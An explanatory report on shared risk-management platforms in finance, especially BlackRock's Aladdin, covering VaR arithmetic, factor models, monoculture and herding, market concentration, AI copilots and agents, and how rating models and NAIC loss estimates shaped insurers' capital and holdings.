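# Shared risk-management platforms in finance and the quiet loss of human control

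## Risk models, shared software and the question of control

A risk platform is software that records everything an investor owns and calculates how much the investor could lose on it. Many platforms can also place trades, check them against the client's rules and keep the accounts. Large investors around the world rely on a small number of these platforms. The best known is Aladdin, which belongs to BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, and tracks positions worth trillions of dollars for BlackRock and other institutions. Each platform contains a risk model, the statistical part that uses a list of holdings and a history of prices to estimate possible losses.

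A risk platform advises and records but does not choose investments, and a portfolio manager can read an alarming figure and do nothing about it. People disagree about whether such software still controls anything, through the rules attached to its figures and through how many people read the same ones. There is little direct evidence of Aladdin's effect on markets.

### Whose money it is

Many people own shares and bonds they did not choose. A nurse pays into a pension fund, which owes her an income decades from now, and the fund's trustees hire an asset manager to invest the contributions. An insurer collects premiums and invests them until it has to pay claims. Other savers buy units in an investment fund directly. A bank lends and trades on its own account, mostly with money it owes to depositors and other lenders, so it bears any losses itself.

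When an asset manager's investments lose money, its clients bear most of the loss. In *The age of asset management?*, a speech he gave as the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, Haldane (2014) called asset management an agency activity, in which the manager acts for the client and the client bears the risk. At that time, BlackRock managed over $4 trillion and had $9 billion of assets of its own. Its managed assets passed $15 trillion in July 2026, according to Euronews' *BlackRock tops $15tn* (2026).

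The Financial Stability Board's *Global Monitoring Report on Nonbank Financial Intermediation 2025* (2025) put the world's financial assets at $503.7 trillion at the end of 2024. Banks held $191.3 trillion of that, while insurers, pension funds, investment funds and other private non-banks held $256.8 trillion, or 51%. The 500 largest asset managers ran $139.9 trillion at the same date, and the top 20 ran 47.0% of that, according to the Thinking Ahead Institute's *The world's largest asset managers 2025* (2025). The 300 largest pension funds had $27.7 trillion in 2025, according to *Top 300-pensioenfondsen groeien in snelste tempo sinds 2017*, a press release from the consultancy WTW. These totals can't be added together, because a pension fund's money also appears in the books of the manager it hires.

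All of these institutions have to measure risk, but for different reasons. Banks do it because the law ties the capital they must hold to the result. Under the rules that followed the 2008 crisis, described in the Bundesbank's *Market risk*, a bank must hold capital equal to at least 3 times its own model's estimate of possible trading losses. The bank checks that estimate against actual results every day, and the multiplier rises if losses exceed the estimate too often.

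Insurers' capital requirements depend on the riskiness of their assets. When a rating agency downgrades a bond, the insurer holding it can face both a fall in the bond's value and a higher capital requirement. For pension funds, the pressure comes from accounting rules. Haldane traced it to standards of the 2000s in Britain and the United States, which made companies value their pension assets at market prices and show any surplus or deficit on the balance sheet. A bad quarter in the markets can therefore leave an engineering firm, for example, reporting a pension deficit.

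Asset managers have less to lose directly, but they can lose clients. Clients find it hard to tell a skilled manager from a lucky one, so they compare the fund with a market index and often limit how far it may deviate from that index. Both sides then need to measure the deviation. An insurer that employs three managers would also like to combine their measurements, which is one ordinary reason for everyone involved to want the same software.

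### A two-asset portfolio, worked through

Take a fund with $100 million, of which $40 million is in shares and $60 million in long-dated government bonds.

Volatility is the standard deviation of returns, usually quoted per year, and measures how widely they scatter around their average. Suppose it is 20% for the shares and 10% for the bonds, which comes to $8 million and $6 million.

The fund's total volatility is not simply $14 million, because the two holdings may not fall together. Correlation captures this. It runs from −1 (the two always move in opposite directions) through 0 (no linear relation) to +1 (they move in lockstep). With ρ for the correlation, and everything in millions of dollars, the volatility of the whole is:

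√(8² + 6² + 2 × ρ × 8 × 6)

This comes to √100, or $10 million, at a correlation of 0, and to the full $14 million at +1. The $4 million difference is the benefit of diversification.

Value at risk, or VaR, uses volatility to estimate potential losses. The rulebook of SAMA, the Saudi central bank, uses the standard wording, which describes VaR as the "worst expected loss" over a given horizon at a chosen confidence level. This wording can easily mislead, because VaR is a threshold that losses should cross only with a small stated probability, and it does not measure how far past the threshold they may go. If returns follow a bell curve around an average of zero (an optimistic assumption, since real markets produce more extreme days than a bell curve does), then 5% of outcomes lie more than 1.645 standard deviations below the average. The fund's one-year VaR at 95% confidence is therefore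 1.645 × $10 million, or about $16.4 million, and the fund should lose more than that in one year out of twenty.

A companion measure, expected shortfall, is the average loss in the cases beyond the threshold, which here is about $20.6 million. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank capital, has moved its market-risk rules to this measure, according to the BIS's *Market risk terminology*.

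Leverage is the use of borrowed money, often measured as total assets divided by the investor's own stake. If the fund's owners had put in $50 million and borrowed the other $50 million, their leverage would be 2. The portfolio and its VaR would be unchanged, but the same loss would equal twice as large a share of their own money.

| Correlation of shares and bonds | Volatility of the fund | One-year 95% VaR | VaR as share of owners' money, no borrowing | The same, at leverage of 2 |
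|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | $7.2m | $11.9m | 12% | 24% |
| 0 | $10.0m | $16.4m | 16% | 33% |
| +0.5 | $12.2m | $20.0m | 20% | 40% |
| +1 | $14.0m | $23.0m | 23% | 46% |

The table also shows how much VaR depends on a single estimate. If the modellers revise the correlation from 0 to 0.5, VaR rises by 22%, even if the fund has not traded and prices have not fallen.

Two assets have one correlation between them. Five thousand securities have about 12.5 million, and no price history is long enough to estimate that many reliably. A factor model gets round the problem by assuming that a few common influences, such as interest rates, oil prices or company size, drive the returns of all the securities, with a residual for whatever is peculiar to each:

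return = (sensitivity to factor 1 × move in factor 1) + (sensitivity to factor 2 × move in factor 2) + … + residual

With fifty factors, the modeller needs 1,225 correlations between them, plus fifty sensitivities for each security. The results are also easier for the user to discuss. If a one-point rise in interest rates costs the bonds 8% and the shares 3%, the example fund loses $4.8 million on its bonds and $1.2 million on its shares, so its exposure to that rise is $6 million.

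The drawback of this convenience is that someone has to choose the factors. If they omit a common influence, a standard factor model treats its effects as risks specific to each security, which diversification appears to remove. The behaviour of other investors who hold the same assets is one common influence that is hard to include.

### Four terms that are easy to confuse

Suppose the fund's model uses a correlation of 0 when the true figure is 0.5. The managers believe their VaR is $16.4 million when it is actually $20.0 million. This is an example of model risk, the chance of a loss or a bad decision because a model is wrong or misused. US bank regulators restated their view of model risk in April 2026, in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced a text from 2011. They say that a sound, accurate model can still carry high risk if a bank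 uses it for the wrong purpose. They also acknowledge that a bank that buys a model may never receive the underlying code, data or method, but they still expect the bank to validate it.

The regulators also recommend assessing model risk in aggregate, because models that share assumptions or data can fail together. This is the right idea, but the guidance covers only common assumptions among a bank's own models. The bank does not have to find out whether its competitors made the same assumptions.

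Monoculture is the wider condition in which many decision-makers rely on the same model, data or provider. If ten funds buy the same poor model, they all make the same errors at the same time, whereas the errors of ten separately built models will differ and may partly cancel out across the market. If the shared model is good, all ten funds are better off, which is why they buy it. *Intelligent financial system* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2024), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, describes several ways machine learning can lead to monoculture. A few firms produce the large datasets on which everyone trains, developers unintentionally settle on similar algorithms, and financial firms buy from the same suppliers. The paper calls the similarity of algorithms "model herding", though it can arise without anyone following anyone else.

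Strictly speaking, herding means that investors act alike, either because they copy one another or because they respond to the same signals and rules. These two causes are hard to tell apart. When a central bank surprises the market and forty funds sell within the hour, the trading record looks much the same whether thirty-nine of them copied the first or all forty reacted to the announcement. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York (2015) criticised earlier empirical work for interpreting clusters of similar trades as herd behaviour without separating the two. For shared risk software, the response to common signals is the more relevant kind of herding.

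*Crowded Spaces and Anomalies* (Chincarini, Lazo-Paz and Moneta, 2023) defines crowded trades as those in which many investors, whatever their motives, hold the same stocks, possibly to the point of exhausting the market's capacity to absorb their sales. Investors often cannot tell that they are in a crowded trade. Stein (2009), in *Sophisticated Investors and Market Efficiency*, centres his argument about professional trading on this problem, which arises because traders using a wide range of strategies cannot know how many peers are entering the same position at the same time.

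Monoculture, crowding and herding can each occur without the others. Ten funds may run identical software and own completely different assets, which is monoculture without crowding. Index funds own nearly the same assets because they track an index, with no risk model involved, and such passive investing made up 39.0% of the assets in the Thinking Ahead Institute's ranking. Ten funds may also hold a crowded position for years without herding, until something gives them all a reason to exit. A count of a platform's clients is therefore evidence only of monoculture. Showing a danger to markets also requires evidence that the clients hold similar positions or react to the platform's numbers in similar ways.

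### Three tests of control

The main worry is about delegation. Trustees who cannot value ten thousand bonds hire a manager who can, and the manager rents a risk model rather than building one. The board writes its limits in terms of the model's output because a limit needs a number, and the regulator asks for the same number to compare firms. Each step is sensible, and nobody seizes control. Yet how these institutions behave together in a bad week for markets may come to depend on estimates that none of them made and few of them could change. Control would be quietly lost if people remained formally in charge but could no longer see, change or answer for the combined outcome. AI agents, which Aldasoro and colleagues describe as systems that pursue longer-term goals in the world with little human intervention, would add another layer of delegation. Some AI researchers fear a society-wide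 version of this process, which they call gradual disempowerment. In finance, the mechanism is plausible, but the loss of control is so far only a fear.

The three tests below are this report's own. They need a baseline because no one has ever controlled a market. Even before computers, prices were the unplanned result of many separate decisions. Showing a loss of control therefore requires evidence that shared software has made matters worse than they would be with many separate systems, or with none.

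*Can the people in charge see what the system does in aggregate?* The example fund's risk manager can see the fund's figure of $16.4 million, but not how many other funds own the same bonds under similar limits, or what would happen if they all tried to get back under those limits in the same week. To pass this test, someone with the authority to act on that information must have it, though not everyone needs it.

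*Can they refuse or change its output in practice?* A formal right to overrule the model means little if a manager would lose her job for using it, or if a firm would need years of work to leave the supplier. The Federal Reserve guidance has a related idea for use inside a bank, called "effective challenge", which means that a model's critics need expertise, independence and enough standing in the organisation to get it changed. Here the same standard applies to a client dealing with its supplier, and to a regulator dealing with a whole market of clients.

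*Is anyone answerable for the combined result?* Suppose the example fund and fifty like it sell bonds in the same week and the price collapses. The supplier's calculation met its specification, the managers kept to their mandates, the clients had approved the limits, and the regulator had asked for limits. Each can account for its own step, and quite possibly each did it well. But to be answerable for the collapse, as the term is used here, a person or body must have both a duty to explain it and the power to change the arrangement that produced it.

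## What Aladdin does and how concentrated the market is

Suppose the $100 million fund, with $40 million in shares and $60 million in bonds, becomes a client of Aladdin (Asset, Liability, Debt and Derivative Investment Network). The steps below follow BlackRock's *Navigate risk and performance with precision*, which describes the platform's risk component, but the arithmetic is a textbook simplification because BlackRock's models are proprietary.

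### One portfolio's path through the system

Aladdin first takes in how much of each security the fund owns and, for each bond, the issuer, interest payments and repayment date. Data suppliers provide the prices. The models then link each holding to the risk factors that move its value. BlackRock reports 5,000 such factors across all asset types and 300 measures of risk and exposure for daily review.

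Next, the models recalculate what the portfolio would be worth if those factors moved. Say the bonds are ten-year government bonds that pay 4% a year and trade at face value, and the scenario is a two-point rise in interest rates. The quick method doubles the bonds' sensitivity of 8.1% per point, giving a loss of 16.2%. Revaluing every future payment at the new rate gives a loss of 14.7%, because this kind of bond becomes less sensitive as rates rise. On $60 million of bonds, the quick method overstates the loss by about $900,000. The error can be much larger for mortgage bonds, since homeowners may repay early. If shares also fall 15% in the scenario, the fund loses $14.8 million in total.

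Users can replay past market events or invent new ones. Aladdin can also draw thousands of random scenarios to produce a range of outcomes, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation.

The last step compares the results with the client's limits. Suppose the client allows a one-year VaR of $18 million and the fund passes at $16.4 million. If the modellers then revise the correlation to 0.5, VaR rises to $20.0 million and the fund breaches the limit. A component called Risk Radar monitors such thresholds and can alert the responsible people automatically.

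The manager can now test remedies before acting. Selling $6.9 million of shares and keeping the cash would bring VaR back to $18 million, and so would selling $15.3 million of bonds. She could also ask the client for a higher limit. The platform prices the remedies and can carry her order through to the market, but she decides which remedy to use.

BlackRock's *Form 10-K* for 2025, its annual report to the US securities regulator, describes how the company keeps its own cash funds within their limits. BlackRock checks the portfolios daily and adjusts any that exceed a limit. A manager who wants a temporary waiver needs approval from a separate credit research team, and such waivers are infrequent.

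### From one workstation to private markets

BlackRock started Aladdin in 1988 on a single workstation, to monitor the young firm's own risks. Its first models dealt with mortgage securities, which were then new and hard to value. In 1994 General Electric hired BlackRock to analyse the troubled mortgage portfolio of Kidder, Peabody, an investment bank it owned. This showed that outsiders would pay for the analysis, and BlackRock began formally offering Aladdin to clients in 2000. The 2008 crisis made risk management urgent for firms with few specialists, and by 2018 Aladdin had 30,000 users in 50 countries. Rob Goldstein, BlackRock's chief operating officer, compared the software to an X-ray machine in InvestmentNews' *BlackRock expands risk analytics tool to wealth managers overseeing billions in assets* (2018).

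Aladdin grew beyond risk management because of the data it already holds. A system with an accurate list of positions can check an order against the client's rules before the trade, send the order, and update the accounts afterwards. Doing all of this in one place also keeps two departments from working from different lists, a common source of error.

Private assets, such as unlisted companies and direct loans, were harder to track because they have no daily market price. BlackRock bought eFront, whose software tracks these investments, for $1.3 billion in 2019, and the data provider Preqin for about $3.2 billion in March 2025. BlackRock also sells a version of Aladdin called Aladdin Wealth to firms that advise individuals.

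Technology and subscription services brought in $2.0 billion in revenue for BlackRock in 2025, about 8% of the company's total, and most of the $2.0 billion came from Aladdin. Revenue from these services rose 24% from the year before, helped by the Preqin purchase. Aladdin clients typically sign long contracts. BlackRock's list of recent clients includes Franklin Templeton, South Korea's National Pension Service and Sumitomo Mitsui Trust Asset Management, a Japanese firm with $620 billion under management.

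### How much money is on the platform

The published figures for Aladdin's size count different things.

| Date | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | About $11tn | Assets on the platform, including $4.1tn that BlackRock managed |
| Early 2020 | $21.6tn | Assets of only a third of Aladdin's 240 clients |
| December 2025 | About $25tn | Assets on the platform, method unclear and figure unconfirmed |
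| December 2025 | $14.0tn | Assets that BlackRock itself manages |
| Mid-2026 | $15.3tn | Assets that BlackRock itself manages |

The 2020 figure of $21.6 trillion has the clearest basis. According to Finadium's *FT*, a summary of a Financial Times investigation, the newspaper added up figures from public documents, which it checked with the companies, and from first-hand accounts. The total is a minimum because these sources covered a third of the clients.

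The evidence for the $25 trillion figure is much weaker. The figure comes from an old version of Wikipedia's *Aladdin (BlackRock)*, which attributed it to BlackRock. The 2013 figure in the table comes from the same version. The description of the technology business in BlackRock's Form 10-K covers revenue, contracts and types of client, but not total assets on the platform.

The $25 trillion figure is also hard to reconcile with the 2020 count. If it includes the $14.0 trillion that BlackRock manages, outside clients have about $11 trillion, but the 2020 count leaves them about $13 trillion even after subtracting all of the $8.7 trillion that BlackRock managed at the end of that year. That would mean the outside business shrank while markets rose and large clients joined. More likely, the two counts used different methods, in which case they can't show a trend.

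Percentages are also unreliable for comparing Aladdin's share over time, because their denominators differ. The 2013 total was about 7% of the world's financial assets, and the 2020 total was about 10% of its stocks and bonds. The $25 trillion figure is 5% of the Financial Stability Board's $503.7 trillion total for all financial assets, but the lower percentage doesn't necessarily mean that Aladdin's share fell.

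BlackRock managed $15.3 trillion in assets in mid-2026 (Almazora, 2026, *BlackRock's rides to record $15.3 trillion in assets on ETF and alternatives*). This figure is separate from platform assets, and it excludes money for which BlackRock only measures risk or gives advice that the client is free to ignore.

Many of the assets on Aladdin are not invested according to its risk models. Of the $14.0 trillion that BlackRock managed at the end of 2025, $9.5 trillion was in index mandates and exchange-traded funds, most of which follow an index rather than a risk model. Some outside clients use Aladdin only as a second opinion. Vanguard, a competitor of BlackRock, told Bloomberg in 2018 that it used Aladdin to supplement its in-house risk tools. Some assets may also be counted twice, since a pension fund and the manager it hires can both record the same bond on Aladdin.

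A better measure would be the value of portfolios whose managers must act when an Aladdin number crosses a set limit. No published total comes close to measuring this. Most positions on the platform are in bonds and similar debt, according to BlackRock's Form 10-K, so any effect on prices should be easier to find in those markets than in shares.

### The rivals

Aladdin's competitors started from different parts of the business, and few of them match it product for product.

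| Product | Owner | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Aladdin | BlackRock | Risk, trading, compliance and accounting in one system |
| Barra | MSCI | Factor models and risk analysis |
| SimCorp and Axioma | Deutsche Börse | Investment management and accounting (SimCorp); factor models (Axioma) |
| PORT | Bloomberg | Portfolio and risk analysis alongside Bloomberg's market data |
| Charles River | State Street | Trading, order management and compliance |

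Two of these owners entered the market through acquisitions. State Street paid $2.6 billion for Charles River in 2018 and built a wider platform around it. Even so, State Street's own fund management arm was an Aladdin client in early 2020, according to Finadium. Deutsche Börse, the German exchange operator, bought SimCorp for about $4.3 billion in 2023, combined it with Axioma and presented the pair as a European alternative to Aladdin.

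Reliable market share figures are scarce. BlackRock said in 2018 that about 20% of the 200 largest asset managers used Aladdin, compared with 2% of the private wealth industry. These figures don't distinguish firms that run everything on Aladdin from those that check a few numbers with it. Without comparable figures for its rivals, they also give only a rough idea of Aladdin's reach.

One pension fund's purchase shows the competition in more detail. The Los Angeles County Employees Retirement Association, or LACERA, had $59.6 billion and wanted a new system to measure risk across the whole fund. Institutional Investor's *Inside a Pension Fund's Search for a Risk Management System* reports that six such platforms competed. LACERA's staff rejected three, including the existing supplier, State Street, whose analysis they considered imprecise. They then spent four months testing MSCI, BlackRock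 and FactSet, another data and analytics firm, on a mock portfolio resembling LACERA's own.

In proposals to LACERA, the Los Angeles County employees' pension fund, MSCI quoted annual fees of $478,000 to $730,000, BlackRock $675,000 to $865,000, and FactSet $780,000 to $910,000. Each comes to roughly a cent for every thousand dollars in the fund. LACERA's staff recommended MSCI, according to *A Regular Meeting of the Board of Investments* (2020), the agenda for the board's 8 January meeting.

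So, at least for risk measurement alone, a large buyer had real alternatives and was prepared to drop its supplier. Switching is harder for a firm that also trades and keeps its accounts on a platform, because it has to move everything at once or run two systems during the move.

Competing platforms do not guarantee independent views of risk. An investor can trade through Charles River and measure risk with another vendor's factor model, so investors on different platforms may rely on the same model. Concentration therefore has to be measured separately for each thing investors share, such as trading platforms and risk models.

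### What clients share and what they don't

Two Aladdin clients might own the same shares and bonds as the example fund. If they use the same model, VaR rises from $16.4 million to $20.0 million for both on the same day. But if one has a limit of $18 million and the other $25 million, only the first is in breach. Even if both are in breach, one may sell shares while the other sells bonds. The overlap between clients can stop at any of five layers.

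| Layer | In the example | Do Aladdin's clients share it? |
|---|---|---|
| Software | The program that calculates VaR | Yes, though they use different parts of it |
| Data | Prices and bond terms | In part: the format is common, but clients add their own data |
| Models | The method behind the move from $16.4m to $20.0m | Yes, where they rely on BlackRock's standard models |
| Settings | The scenario, the time horizon and the $18m limit | Unknown: clients can choose their own |
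| Decisions | Selling shares, selling bonds or raising the limit | No direct evidence that they do |

Most of the evidence for the upper rows comes from BlackRock's own marketing. BlackRock's *Investment solutions for asset managers* advertises a common data language and a "user-provider model", in which BlackRock invests with the same platform it sells. Clients pay in large part for consistency, because it lets them combine their managers' figures.

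Even the software varies somewhat in where it runs. Amazon's *BlackRock partners with AWS to deliver Aladdin on secure scalable cloud infrastructure* (2025) announced that clients would be able to run Aladdin on Amazon's cloud, in addition to the existing options. A failure at one cloud company therefore might not stop every client, but an error in a standard model would still reach users on any cloud.

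Aladdin's clients do not necessarily use all of BlackRock's model assumptions. Aladdin Studio, a set of tools, lets a client's programmers access the platform's data and analytics and build their own applications, so a client can in principle replace one of BlackRock's assumptions with its own. How many clients do this is unknown and can't be inferred from the total number of clients.

### The groupthink objection

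LACERA's staff liked Aladdin's ease of use and BlackRock's expertise in bonds, among other things. One of their objections was the potential for "groupthink", because BlackRock's own asset management teams use the same platform. A pension fund buys a risk system partly to check on its investment managers, and the check is less useful if it shares their blind spots. This concern is narrower than a warning about the whole financial system, which is how people often cite it.

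The groupthink concern was also one reason among several, and nothing in the published account shows that it was decisive. BlackRock offered limited help with data after installation, so LACERA would have needed an analyst to load and check information on its private investments. MSCI offered more help and a lower price range.

Other critics do make the wider claim. Jim McCaughan, a former chief executive of Principal Global Investors, told the Financial Times that anything close to an oligopoly in risk management would be especially dangerous if the system had a weakness. Critics argue that investors who respond to the same warnings may all react to a war or a pandemic in the same way, and may feel less responsible for their own portfolios. Klaus Holse, then chief executive of SimCorp, which sells a competing product, said in 2018 that some of his clients avoided Aladdin because if it failed,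 "everyone fails". He was describing an outage, which is a different danger from a shared modelling error. An outage stops investors from seeing their positions or trading, and everyone notices it within minutes, whereas a system with a modelling error keeps running normally, possibly for years. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority was also concerned with outages when it warned in January 2020 about the failure of a large portfolio and risk system.

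Goldstein has replied for BlackRock that Aladdin supports portfolio managers and does not replace them. He told Bloomberg that each client uses it differently, and compared it to a car's dashboard, which doesn't tell the driver where to go. He has also said that Aladdin faces strong competition.

This is a good answer to the claim that Aladdin runs its clients' money, because knowing that two funds are clients does not tell you what either will do next, as the two remedies for the example fund's breach show. It is a weaker answer to the worry about models. Clients with different aims can still share a model's errors, just as drivers going to different places will all break the speed limit if their speedometers read ten per cent low. BlackRock's reply about settings is also plausible, but it rests on the company's word. Goldstein told investors in 2018 that Aladdin could become "the language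 of portfolio construction", and the closer it comes to that, the more its users will have in common.

### Copilots, agents and Asimov

BlackRock has been adding generative AI to Aladdin since 2023, when it gave ten eFront clients a private preview of an assistant. It later added a similar assistant, Aladdin Copilot, to the main platform. Users ask questions in ordinary language, and Copilot finds the answers in the system's data. *Aladdin Wealth™ Launches AI-Enabled Commentary Tool for Wealth Advisors* (2025) describes a tool that uses a portfolio's risk analysis and the client's preferences to draft a short explanation for a financial adviser to use. Morgan Stanley was the first to install it.

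This feature comes between the model and the decision. Before it, two advisers who saw the same risk figure might have explained it differently, and one might have dismissed it. With the tool, both start from text that the same system drafted. They can still rewrite it, but we can't tell from the product's launch whether they usually do.

According to Natale (2026), in *BlackRock Aladdin prioritizing semantic layer for agentic AI*, the Aladdin team is concentrating on a semantic layer before it rolls out AI for a range of tasks. A semantic layer is a set of agreed definitions that software uses to interpret data. For example, if a user asks for a fund's exposure to a particular bank, an AI agent has to know whether to include the bank's shares, its bonds, and derivatives that refer to either. People in an investment firm often know this from experience, but an agent without the definition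 may return a precise figure for the wrong set of holdings. Common definitions should prevent many such mistakes, though a wrong definition would affect every agent that relies on it.

Outside AI systems are also connecting to BlackRock. Anthropic launched Claude for Financial Advisors on 14 September 2026 with links to BlackRock, the broker Charles Schwab and other industry platforms, according to Insider Monkey's *Anthropic Just Put Claude Inside Schwab and BlackRock*. The headline overstates the news, because a link to BlackRock does not necessarily give Claude access to Aladdin's risk models or permission to trade.

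BlackRock's most developed use of agents is Asimov, a research platform for its own portfolio managers. Two BlackRock engineers were scheduled to present it at a software conference in November 2026. The session description, QCon San Francisco's *Inside Asimov* (2026), says that the platform processes about 150,000 documents a week to keep research on 10,000 companies up to date. Its agents help investors study a company and notice when new information bears on their reasons for owning it.

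Asimov's designers did not want to force every team to work the same way, so investors can build their own tools on the shared data. They have created more than 1,000 dashboards and applications. BlackRock has promoted more than 30 of these to a catalogue that other teams can use, so one team's method can quickly become common practice inside the firm. However, Asimov serves BlackRock's investors, and there is no sign that Aladdin's outside clients receive or act on its research.

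## How risk numbers decide where capital goes

A risk figure starts to affect where money goes when someone attaches a rule to it. A client writes a risk limit into the manager's mandate, a firm sets its traders a VaR limit, or a regulator makes an investor hold capital in proportion to the figure. The manager still picks the investments, but the rule limits how much of each she can hold.

### Mandates, VaR limits and capital charges

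Mandates often limit tracking error, the standard deviation of the difference between a fund's return and its index's return. Suppose a client caps it at 2% a year. One company makes up 5% of the index, and the risk model estimates the volatility of its shares, relative to the rest of the index, at 25%. A manager who likes the company can raise her holding to 13% of the fund, because the extra 8 percentage points multiplied by 25% equals the 2% limit.

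A manager who thinks the company is badly overpriced and owns none of it has a tracking error of 1.25% (5% × 25%), more than half of what her mandate allows. She can avoid this tracking error only by holding the company at its index weight, whatever she thinks of its price.

An internal VaR limit applies to the whole portfolio. A bank's bond desk might have a one-year VaR limit of $16.4 million, which allows a volatility of $10 million if returns follow a bell curve. The desk can borrow at 4% to buy two bonds, A and B, that both yield 6%. The risk model estimates A's volatility at 10% a year and B's at 5%, with no correlation between them. The desk can therefore hold $100 million of A or $200 million of B within its limit, and it would earn twice as much from B.

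A mix of the two earns a little more still. The best mix holds four times as much B as A, rather than twice as much, because the formula squares the volatilities. Now suppose the model is wrong and B is just as risky as A.

| Holding | Bond A | Bond B | Yearly income after borrowing costs | VaR according to the model | True VaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A | $100m | none | $2.0m | $16.4m | $16.4m |
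| Only B | none | $200m | $4.0m | $16.4m | $32.9m |
| Best mix under the model | $45m | $179m | $4.5m | $16.4m | $30.3m |
| Best mix if the model were right about B | $71m | $71m | $2.8m | $13.0m | $16.4m |

The error moves $26 million out of A and $108 million into B. It nearly doubles the desk's true VaR, but the reported figure stays at the limit and nobody on the desk has broken a rule. If fifty desks rent the same model, they all want more of B, and B's issuer can borrow more cheaply than it should. When someone corrects the estimate, all fifty desks exceed their limits at once.

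An insurer can't waive a capital charge the way a firm can waive its own VaR limit or a client can renegotiate a mandate. In the years that *Regulatory Forbearance in the U.S. Insurance Industry* (Becker, Opp and Saidi, 2020) covers, American regulators sorted bonds into six categories. Category 1 covered ratings from AAA to A, and a life insurer needed capital equal to 0.4% of such a bond's book value (its value in the insurer's accounts). The charge was 1.3% in category 2 (BBB) and 4.6% in category 3 (BB). With $10 million of spare capital, an insurer could therefore hold $769 million of BBB bonds or $217 million of BB bonds. The formula didn't account for how likely the bonds were to default together.

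Such charges can affect prices as well as holdings. Murray and Nikolova, in *The Bond Pricing Implications of Rating-Based Capital Requirements*, found that insurers have little demand for bonds rated just above the investment-grade line (between BBB and BB), and that these bonds earn higher returns than others. This implies that the companies issuing them pay more to borrow. The pattern did not exist before the capital requirements took effect in 1993, which is good evidence that the rule caused it.

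### Rating models and structured credit before 2008

A credit rating is a risk estimate that thousands of investors share. Before 2008, American insurance regulators converted these ratings directly into capital categories, so an insurer that bought a rated bond had no say in the risk estimate.

Ratings depended especially on models in structured credit, where a bank pools loans and sells claims on the pool in slices, called tranches, that take losses in a fixed order. Suppose a pool holds a thousand mortgages of $100,000 each, and the junior tranches absorb the first $10 million of losses. Each borrower has a 5% chance of defaulting, and each default costs half the loan, so the expected loss is $2.5 million. The $90 million senior tranche loses money only if more than 200 borrowers default, while the expected number is 50. If defaults are independent, this is practically impossible, and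 the highest rating is justified.

But the borrowers share a housing market. Suppose that in nineteen years out of twenty about 3.2% of them default, and in the twentieth house prices fall and 40% default. The average is still 5%, but in the bad year the pool loses $20 million and the senior tranche loses $10 million of its $90 million. A modeller who gets the average right but ignores the shared housing market will rate the tranche far too highly.

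An AAA tranche fell into the same capital category as an AAA corporate bond. If the tranche paid slightly more, an insurer could earn the extra yield without holding more capital, and every other insurer could make the same calculation from the same rating. Hunt (2010), in *Rating Dependent Regulation of Insurance*, argues that this reliance on ratings let insurers buy novel products as long as the ratings were high. According to Becker and colleagues, mortgage securities not backed by a federal agency rose from 12.3% of American insurers' bond holdings at the end of 2005 to 14.7% at the end of 2008.

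The rating agencies then revised their forecasts of losses on residential mortgages, often to 20 times the original figure. They lowered the ratings of nearly 70% of originally AAA-rated securities to below investment grade, according to the regulators' own account, NAIC's *Structured Securities Project* (2024). This shows how wrong a widely shared estimate was. It is weaker evidence of how much money the ratings attracted, because rising house prices also attracted buyers and the insurers' share grew by only 2.4 percentage points.

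### How PIMCO and BlackRock came to set insurers' capital

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) coordinates the state officials who regulate American insurers. It has no formal authority over insurers, but Becker and Opp (2013), in *Regulatory reform and risk-taking*, describe it as effectively in charge of the technical rules. Under the existing rules, the downgrades would have raised life insurers' capital requirement for mortgage securities from about $2 billion to more than $14 billion at the end of 2009, when many insurers had just taken heavy losses.

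The NAIC stopped using ratings for these mortgage securities and instead paid PIMCO, a large bond manager, to estimate losses on the residential ones from the end of 2009. A year later it hired BlackRock to do the same for the commercial ones. BlackRock became the sole modeller for both when it took over the residential work in 2016, under a three-year contract reported in GlobalCapital's *Blackrock takes RMBS contract from Pimco for NAIC modelling*. The NAIC was buying loss estimates, not a subscription to Aladdin. But insurers had to use these estimates to calculate their capital, while an Aladdin client can ignore a figure it distrusts.

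The modeller sets out scenarios for the economy, estimates loan defaults in each, works out which tranches bear the losses, and then values the remaining payments. The first round covered 22,000 securities. The NAIC works with the modellers on the economic assumptions, and in 2010 it planned public meetings to discuss them, according to GlobeSt's *BlackRock Tapped to Judge CMBS Risk* (2010).

The NAIC's formula turned these estimates into capital requirements. Suppose a life insurer owns a bond with a face value of $100 million, carries it at $90 million, and receives an expected loss estimate of 12%. The regulator values the bond at $88 million, so the insurer's books overstate it by $2 million, or 2.2% of book value. That gap puts the bond in category 2, where the capital charge is 1.3% of book value, or $1.17 million. If the modeller raises the loss estimate to 13%, the gap grows to 3.3%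 and the bond moves to category 3, where the charge is $4.14 million, more than three times as much.

Capital is supposed to protect an insurer against unexpected losses, but this formula covered only expected ones. Becker and Opp illustrate this with a $100 bond that has a 5% chance of paying nothing. Under the formula, an insurer that carries the bond at $95 needs almost no capital, although it could lose the full $95. Losses on thousands of independent bonds would average out, as deaths do across a life insurer's policies, but mortgage securities tend to fail together.

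Most insurers had already written these bonds down close to market value, so the capital requirement nearly vanished. Becker and colleagues put the relief at over $18 billion by 2010. Becker and Opp's earlier estimate was about $15.6 billion for 2012, when insurers needed $3.73 billion in capital instead of the $19.36 billion that ratings would have required.

The NAIC's categories affected investment decisions, although the NAIC has said they are "not produced to aid the investment decision-making process". High-yield bonds, which are rated below investment grade, made up 22% of insurers' mortgage securities in 2009, mostly because of downgrades. By 2015 the share had risen to 34%, while it stayed at about 5% in the rest of their bond portfolios. Mortgage securities made up only 8% of insurers' bond holdings that year, but 40% of their high-yield bonds.

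Insurers might have kept the bonds because they expected a recovery. To separate this from the effect of the capital charge, Becker and colleagues compared positions just above and just below the boundaries between categories. These positions have nearly the same estimated risk but different charges. Two insurers can hold the same bond on opposite sides of a boundary because they record it at different values. Life insurers were 1.2 to 6.3 percentage points more likely to sell when a position fell on the side with the higher charge. For comparison, insurers sold some or all of about 13% of their bond positions in an average year. Property and casualty insurers, which cover property such as houses and cars, reacted at only one of the five boundaries.

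The reform also changed what insurers bought. According to Becker and Opp, 92.5% of their purchases of new commercial mortgage securities were investment grade in the two years before the reform, compared with 47.0% in the two years after. For corporate bonds, which the reform did not cover, the share barely changed, from 91.3% to 89.1%. But few new mortgage securities were issued in those years, so these purchases added only modestly to the industry's overall risk.

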